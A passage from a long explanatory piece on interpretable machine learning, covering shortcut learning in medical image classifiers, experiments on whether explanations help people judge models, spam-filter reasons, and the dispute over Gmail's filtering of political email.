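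Tests at other hospitals can miss shortcuts too. In both of the COVID-19 datasets, men were more likely than women to have the disease, and a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. It could therefore use sex as a clue, which would still help its score at a new hospital. In a more dangerous example from Zech and colleagues, X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. A network that detected tubes might score well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. As with asthma, the misleading pattern comes from good medical practice, so it is present everywhere. A heatmap that highlighted the tube could expose the shortcut.

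### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know whether it relies on a shortcut, or what the shortcut is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations under those conditions in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. For one shortcut, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the answers to the class it was paired with, and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

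When an image contained the tag, heatmaps for the shortcut network highlighted it, but heatmaps for the sound network often did too. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the shortcut network and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. On dog photos, they scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the shortcut network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one, so someone who saw a highlighted tag could hardly have told which network produced the heatmap. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

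The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
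| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how much a model's output depends on an idea that a person has defined beforehand, such as stripes. Only the group given both these scores and a warning had a median rating for the shortcut model below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. Judging by the medians, that seems slightly too harsh, since heatmaps and concept scores lowered the unwarned group's rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But a 3 means that people were undecided about a model they should have rejected.

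*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged this result. It proposed another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argued that some explanations may be effective.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an image helps only if the person using the model notices the problem and acts on it. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the medical news publication The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, but that nobody had established whether they do.

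*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 clinicians from 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two descriptions came without a model's prediction, and the clinicians' accuracy on these, 73.0%, was the baseline. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. For these six, 226 clinicians also saw image explanations and 231 did not. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

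| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced that harm by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no good reason to rely on one.

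The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. One possible reason this didn't help is that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not which property of those pixels matters. Ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician might mistake a highlighted rib for a highlighted patch of lung. The clinicians were also working on written cases in a survey, and might be more careful with real patients or after seeing the same model fail repeatedly.

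### Newer methods

Researchers can respond to these results by checking the data for shortcuts before using it to train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that checks large X-ray collections and picks out images for people to review. Neither method requires anyone to interpret a heatmap, but they can find only the properties they check for.

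Other researchers summarise many explanations at once, so that people don't have to judge a model from a few heatmaps. *DEXTER* (2025) describes an image classifier's behaviour in words. It showed that none of the five most important features for one classifier's "dog sled" category included a sled. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a similar method for sound. It cuts out the parts of each recording that drove the classifier's decision, has AI models caption them, and uses a language model to list the recurring concepts. A person then reads the short list and decides which concepts don't belong.

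Explanations can also help to correct a model. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A program alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer.
2. A "teacher", which can be a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether to use the altered one.
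3. The classifier trains again with the chosen images added.

For example, if adding snow to a photo of a husky makes the classifier label it "wolf", training on the altered photo with the correct label, "husky", weakens the classifier's association between snow and wolves.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared the counterexample method with four others under difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong shortcut that also appeared in the validation images. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the rest, and the counterexample method was the most consistent. This is encouraging, although Bender helped invent it. Most of the experiments in the 2025 paper also used a teacher model trained on data without the artificial shortcut, so these experiments relied on information that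 a real engineer would lack.

Finding the shortcut is still the harder part. Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps from many images into groups so that unusual ones stand out. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, people mark the concepts that a model should not use, but their instructions include a warning to expect shortcuts and the example of the wolf in the snow. These people are closer to the warned group in the 2022 experiment than to the unwarned one.

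### When image explanations worked

The students in the husky experiment were given no warning, but the shortcut, snow, was easy to see. They also had two revealing mistakes to compare and were asked directly how the classifier worked. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and judging the model was at most a side task. The COVID-19 auditors had seen an AUC fall from 0.992 to 0.76 and were looking for the reason. By contrast, the teams before them had excellent test scores and little reason to doubt the few heatmaps they published.

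Image explanations seem to work best for diagnosing a model that somebody already distrusts. Testing the model on images from elsewhere is a good way to find reasons for distrust, and it requires no theory about what the fault might be. If a heatmap then suggests that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, somebody still has to alter that part and see whether the output changes, because heatmaps can highlight a tag that a sound model ignores. Testing on outside images won't reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital, like the chest tube, so a specialist has to think of the possibility before anyone knows which heatmaps to check.

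## Apartment-price experiments on how people use a model they can see into

Engineers inspect a model to find faults, but most people who work with one are trying to make a decision. The hope is that a readable model helps them follow its correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones.

Researchers can measure felt trust by asking people how confident they are in a model. To find out whether that trust is deserved, they have to check whether people accept the model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Among the fraud reviewers described earlier, explanations raised only felt trust. Few researchers measure either felt or deserved trust. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 128 that tested explanations on people.

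### Two inputs or eight, open or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of readable models. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Most people also had help from a model, which in its simplest version used only two of those facts:

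price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used all eight. Some people saw their version's coefficients while others saw only its predictions, which made four conditions. A fifth group had no model. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

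In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were meant to expose a weakness in the model, which adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are. Both had one bedroom, but the first was a real apartment with two bathrooms and the second was an invented one with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

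| What the researchers measured | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Predicting what the model will say | People who saw the two-input model's coefficients did best. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind those who saw none. |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | People with the open two-input model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model. |
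| Noticing a large mistake | On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. |

Following the model was a good idea on the ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate on average than the people using it. Participants with the open two-input model reported more confidence in their model than those with the hidden eight-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely.

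The two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, and the two versions of the model predicted about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People with any version of the model estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people with no model. Seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction.

A second experiment, with 750 people, used prices one-tenth as high in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results for all three measures were much the same, although the difference in stated confidence disappeared.

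### Too much information

The third experiment gave a different result. This time 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People again gave similar weight to the open two-input model and the hidden eight-input model, and also to the hidden model when the researchers labelled it "Human Expert". But this time, people who saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes.

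Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why the earlier penalty had vanished. The first was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd, but people who have already priced the apartment themselves have had a chance to notice. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the model well had guessed high, which may have pulled their own estimates up.

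The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step to remove that anchor. Everyone used the two-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, to judge two one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartments. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out this unusual combination. Among those who didn't, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices. The message led people to depart further from the model, and the gap between the visible and hidden versions was no longer significant.

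This favours overload over anchoring as the explanation, since the penalty remained without the anchor. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody measured what people looked at. For the smaller of the two apartments, some of the gap may also have remained with the message (p = 0.10). The researchers still make three suggestions that are easy to try: warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

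The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its equation, where the large value given to a bathroom is obvious. The coefficients therefore helped the researchers find a fault but hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment. The participants were also laypeople who were paid a flat fee and earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. Another experiment on a readable model, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), asked people to predict demand for bikes. Those who could see into the model had an average error of 108.75, about 6% lower than the 115.90 for those who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

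### Are people and models more accurate together?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model was much more accurate than the people in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. For the apartment-price data, for example, they list an average error of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. In such a case, an explanation can improve results just by persuading people to copy the model, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

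Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the model got 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence got 89%, better than either alone. When the researchers added LIME explanations, which highlighted the most influential words, people got 88%.

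In all three tasks, none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the model's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's chosen answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. Following a model when it is wrong is called overreliance. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved people's accuracy on the model's mistakes by about 5%. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

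The researchers also wrote some explanations by hand to see whether better ones would help. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these rated the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but accuracy did not improve significantly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes two earlier studies and suggests a reason. The explanations added little to what people could already see when judging the sentiment of a text, but all three kinds helped with the harder task of detecting deception.

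### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

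The researchers tested this on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time and highlighted a path to its chosen exit as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, on a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance.
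- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were tedious to follow and did no better than giving no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because a user can confirm the answer by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Checking the apartment equation confirms only that the arithmetic is correct, so someone who checks every step will still get $1.5 million for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Most explanations of risk scores and image classifiers also leave the user to judge whether the reasons given for an answer are good enough.

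Paying people to be accurate has limits too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. Rewards for accuracy made people seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI.

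### The average effect of explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Including an explanation made no significant difference.

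Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With the same set-up for spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

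*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks and provides the best recent estimate of the effect of explanations themselves. People who received predictions with explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52, with a 95% margin of error from 0.28 to 0.76). Their advantage over people who received predictions alone was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.09 means a random person with explanations beats a random person with predictions alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would be no effect.

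Even that advantage may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies least at risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment, and 0.28 in the studies most at risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that listed influential inputs, those that showed similar examples and those that described what would change the prediction.

Although the average effect is small, explanations may still work well in particular jobs. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that experts did better on inspection tasks when given heatmaps. This fits the maze results if an inspector can decide by looking at the highlighted spot. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, also found a benefit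 among 4,302 laypeople who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Both meta-analyses measured performance, not trust, and accuracy can rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they successfully overruled went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these changes would raise overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points if the AI were right three times out of four, and would raise it at least slightly for any AI that was right more than a third of the time. The study describes the result as an improvement in "appropriate reliance", but also states that there is no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish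 correct advice from incorrect advice.

Results for clinicians are more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. The trial of biased models described earlier found no clear evidence that explanations protected them from this.

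Asking people how much they trust a model is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more tended to report relying on it more.

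## Email filters that show their reasons

Participants in the apartment experiments could see the model's coefficients but could not change them. Email users are better placed to benefit from a model's reasons because they know which messages they want, they see the filter's mistakes every day, and some filters let them correct the reasons directly.

### How a word-counting filter reaches a verdict

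A classic type of spam filter, called naive Bayes, counts how often each word has appeared in past spam and in past normal mail. It estimates the probability of each word in spam as

(appearances of the word in spam + 1) / (appearances of all words in spam + number of different words)

and does the same for normal mail. Without the added 1, a word that had never appeared in normal mail would have a probability of zero there, and a single use of it would condemn any message.

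Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter knows only four words and that 40% of past messages were spam.

| Word | Appearances in spam | Probability in spam | Appearances in normal mail | Probability in normal mail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 29 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.005 | 60 |
| free | 49 | 0.50 | 19 | 0.10 | 5 |
| meeting | 3 | 0.04 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| thanks | 15 | 0.16 | 78 | 0.395 | 0.41 |

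A new message contains "prize", "free" and "meeting" once each. The filter starts with the overall odds of spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word: (0.4 / 0.6) × 60 × 5 × 0.08 = 16. Odds of 16 to 1 mean a 94% chance of spam. The ratios are the reasons for the verdict. "Prize" raised the odds the most, "free" raised them less, and "meeting" lowered them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so naive Bayes is a weighted sum like the loan equation, with one coefficient per word.

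The filter is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within spam and within normal mail. If spammers nearly always use "free" and "prize" together, the filter counts one clue twice. The ratios still show exactly how the filter reached 94%, but the true chance of spam would be lower.

SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers have used since the early 2000s, also gives reasons for each decision. It checks a message against a long list of rules, each worth a set number of points, and by default treats a total of 5 or more as spam. It then writes the total and the names of the matching rules in the message's header, a block of technical information that email programs normally hide. A header might contain this:

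`score=6.1 required=5.0 tests=BAYES_99,SUBJ_ALL_CAPS,URIBL_ABUSE_SURBL`

The first rule means that a built-in naive Bayes filter put the chance of spam at 99% or more. The second means that the subject line was all in capitals, and the third that the message linked to a website on the SURBL blocklist. If the filter keeps catching a wanted newsletter because of its capitals, the person running the mail server can reduce the points for that rule. The header doesn't include SURBL's reason for listing the website.

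### Letting people correct the reasons

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested whether ordinary users could improve a message sorter by editing its reasons. Their prototype looked like an email program and used naive Bayes to sort messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It started with 1,185 unlabelled messages and five labelled ones in each folder.

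The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Of these, 37 could only label messages by assigning them to a folder. The other 40 could also see and edit the sorter's reasons:

- For each message, they saw a cloud of the words that affected the prediction, with larger type for words that favoured one folder more strongly. A chart below it showed how many messages each folder held, which set the starting odds.
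- Another panel listed every word the sorter used, with a bar for each folder. People could add words, delete them, or drag a bar up or down to change a word's weight.

Dragging a bar changed the "+1" in the formula above. For example, raising it to 20 for "goalie" in the hockey folder would make the sorter count 20 extra occurrences of the word there instead of one.

The researchers measured accuracy with a score called F1. For the hockey folder, precision is the share of messages sorted into it that belong there, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that end up in it. F1 combines the two:

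F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect sorter has an F1 score of 1. A sorter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, slightly below the plain average of 0.75, because F1 penalises a sorter that does well on only one of the two measures.

| Average per person | Labels only | Explanations and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
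| Final F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the sorter, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who saw explanations used the editing tools heavily. On average they added 34.5 words, adjusted 18.3 and deleted 8.2, including most of the ten words the program had chosen at the start. Each of their actions improved the sorter about twice as much as an action in the labels-only group, and they ended up with a better sorter.

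That result depends on the short list of words. The labels-only group's sorter used just ten words, which the program chose again after each label. When the researchers later retrained everyone's sorter on all the words in the messages that person had labelled, the labels-only group did better. This comparison ignored the word edits, so it mainly shows that training on 182 labels works better than training on 47. But both groups had the same half hour, and labelling was quick enough that people who knew less about the sorter could train a better one. Nobody tested a sorter that combined all the words with people's edits. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that mixing labelling and editing may work best when labelling is easy.

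The 0.94 may also overstate the sorter's performance. The messages came from the same newsgroup collection as those used for the religion classifier described earlier, and the sorter could use senders' names as well as the text. With every word available, it could learn who usually wrote about hockey, which would help on this collection but not on messages from new senders. In a real inbox, however, the sender is often a good reason to file a message in a particular folder.

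The 52% advantage in understanding comes from a test that asked people how the program would sort 12 short messages about swimming and tennis, and graded only the reasons they gave. About three-quarters of the gap came from words with no obvious link to either sport, on which people with explanations scored 6.8 out of 8 and those without scored 2.8. But the people with explanations could see a list of the important words during the test, so their score partly reflects their ability to read the list. Most people in both groups failed to notice that folder size mattered, even though the explanations included a chart of it. Better understanding was only weakly correlated with a better sorter (0.28).

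Because the same group got both the explanations and the editing tools, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People who had both rated the program slightly more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6), and there was no sign that they found the task harder.

### Deleting words that should not matter

People can correct a black box in a similar way if a post hoc method lists the words the model relies on. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, laypeople improved a religion classifier that had relied on words from message headers. The researchers used LIME to list ten influential words for each of ten posts, and asked people to mark the words the classifier should ignore.

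Ten people each marked words to remove, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then worked on each of the ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. None of the participants knew about the outside web pages the researchers used to test the classifiers. The three rounds removed about 200 words. The participants largely agreed on what to remove, with at least half of them choosing 174 of the words and all of them choosing 68.

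The classifiers improved most when a program picked posts whose explanations together covered as many influential words as possible. When it picked posts at random, people removed only 157 words and the classifiers improved less. Deleting words can't give a classifier better clues, so even the version that the researchers had cleaned by hand got nearly a third of the outside pages wrong.

People also have to recognise bad clues. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a naive Bayes classifier that separated newsgroup posts about cryptography from posts about electronics. For one post, LIME listed the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". David Sternlight was a frequent poster in the cryptography newsgroup, and Netcom was his internet provider, so the classifier was at least partly recognising a person, the kind of shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues had warned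 about. LIME had exposed this shortcut, but the paper calls the words relevant and says that they make the model seem very credible.

### Spammers can use the reasons too

The information that helps a user fix a filter can also help a spammer get past it. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that spammers can disguise their messages by adding words typical of ordinary mail. This works better if they know which words lower a message's spam score in a particular filter. Loan applicants can sometimes game a credit score in a similar way, but spammers can try again millions of times at almost no cost.

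How much an explanation helps spammers depends on who can see it. SpamAssassin's rules are public, so a spammer can run the filter on a draft before sending it. Kulesza and colleagues' program had a different word list for each user, which a spammer could not easily see. Keeping a filter secret gives only partial protection, because anyone can open a free email account, send it test messages and see which reach the inbox.

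Large email providers have moved to filters that people can't read like a list of words. Google announced in 2015 that Gmail had started using a neural network to catch spam. It reported that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. PhoneArena's *Gmail gains new machine learning models to block phishing and spam messages* repeats Google's figure of more than 99.9% accuracy at blocking spam and phishing (email that tries to steal passwords or money).

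These results are excellent, and no published figures show a readable filter matching them on Gmail's mail. But they are averages over an enormous amount of email, so a filter could achieve them and still misplace most of the messages in one small category. American Republicans have long accused Gmail of doing this to their campaign emails.

### What outsiders could establish about Gmail

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during the 2020 US election and signed up for emails from 236 candidates. They collected 318,108 emails in five months. In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8% for Democrats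 and 75.4% for Republicans, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats.

To check whether the parties wrote different kinds of email, the researchers compared Republican and Democratic emails with similar length, links and use of capitals, and then emails on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, so writing style is unlikely to explain most of it. But the researchers could not match emails by how often other Gmail users had complained about the sender, because they did not have that data.

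Users' choices made a large difference. In accounts where the researchers repeatedly moved all campaign emails out of the spam folder, Gmail's spam rate fell to 5.3% for Republican emails and zero for Democratic ones. The researchers wrote that they had no reason to think the bias was deliberate.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail was sending its end-of-month fundraising emails to spam. The RNC had run its own experiment with two sets of emails that differed only in which version of its donation page they linked to. One set reached inboxes at a normal rate, while almost all of the other went to spam.

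This was good evidence that the link mattered, but it undermined the claim of political bias, because a filter biased against the RNC should have blocked both sets. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made this point when it dismissed *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), and the RNC's lawyer conceded that the experiment did not show political filtering. Google had suggested several other causes, including user complaints and a fault in how the RNC authenticated its emails. The RNC's contractors said they had found no such fault and no rise in complaints.

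The RNC then added an allegation, described by the law professor Eric Goldman in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), that the problem had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email than before. That looks suspicious, but the RNC also said that it was targeting people who had recently engaged with its emails. Depending on when the targeting started, it could have improved delivery without any change by Google.

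The district court dismissed the case again in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The ruling rests on legal grounds, such as the RNC not being a Gmail user, and does not decide whether the filter was biased. No trial examined how the filter worked. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) recounts that the Federal Election Commission had also dismissed a Republican complaint about Gmail.

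### The blocklist behind a warning

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025, this time over WinRed, a platform that collects donations for Republicans. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, sent emails that were identical except for a link to either WinRed or ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. According to the conservative outlet Townhall, the WinRed version went to spam with a warning and the ActBlue version went to the inbox.

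On 28 August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned the head of Google's parent company that partisan filtering in Gmail could break consumer-protection law and lead to an investigation (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). His letter relies on press reports and public complaints, and contains no new test of the filter. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

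This time, at least part of the cause became public. According to a New York Post story that appears in a blog post by Horton (2025), WinRed was on SURBL, the blocklist in the SpamAssassin example above, and Gmail had been using SURBL's data. SURBL told WinRed on 20 August that it would remove the listing, but did not explain the reason for it. Google confirmed that it had stopped using the data.

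Targeted Victory first alerted Google on 30 June, so it took about seven weeks to get that answer from SURBL. A SpamAssassin header would have named the blocklist in the first email it caught, but it would not have shown whether WinRed deserved to be listed. Experts who track spam, cited in Krebs (2025), say WinRed's emails were blocked more than ActBlue's because its sending methods were much more like a spammer's. An opinion piece critical of Gmail, the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, quotes Krebs's main figure that in late July, emails with WinRed links hit spam traps at about four times the rate of ActBlue emails. Spam traps are addresses that no real person uses, so emails sent to them suggest a carelessly assembled mailing list.

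Swapping links can show that a filter penalises a link, but not that the reason is political. In January 2026 the email company Loops ran similar tests after some customers' messages arrived with alarming warnings. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Gmail is flagging YouTube shortlinks as phishing*, traced the problem to shortened links to YouTube, which Google owns.

Misfiltered email can do serious harm even if nobody intended it. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods in 2025 when WinRed emails were landing in spam. They estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first online gift, so the dollar figure may depend heavily on how they valued each donor. In the summer period, first-time donations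 fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, which is hard to blame on political bias at Google alone.

On 30 September 2025 Google removed two charts that showed senders how Gmail rated their reputation, according to InboxAlly's *Google Postmaster Tools Update September 2025*. The charts were one of the few ways senders could see how Gmail's filter judged them. Outsiders can still count which emails go to spam. In March 2026 a Republican project called Inbox.GOP reported serious bias after reviewing more than 12,000 emails, according to Townhall. But even a large review can't show why the filter treated emails differently.

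Google began a programme on 8 September 2026 that lets campaigns bypass the filter, Greenwood reports. Registered campaigns that pass identity checks can have their emails delivered to Gmail inboxes if users mark no more than 0.3% of them as spam over 14 days, or 3,000 complaints per million emails. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that users would be "flooded with unwanted political spam".

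Unlike the filter, the 0.3% limit is a rule any campaign can understand and act on. Publishing it is also less risky than publishing a list of innocent words, because the most obvious way for a campaign to stay under the limit is to stop emailing people who don't want its emails.

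## The home-loan contest: how much accuracy an interpretable credit model gives up

In consumer credit, anyone can test whether a readable model matches a neural network's accuracy, which outsiders can't do for Gmail's filter. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the best-known American credit score, released real loan data for a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge.

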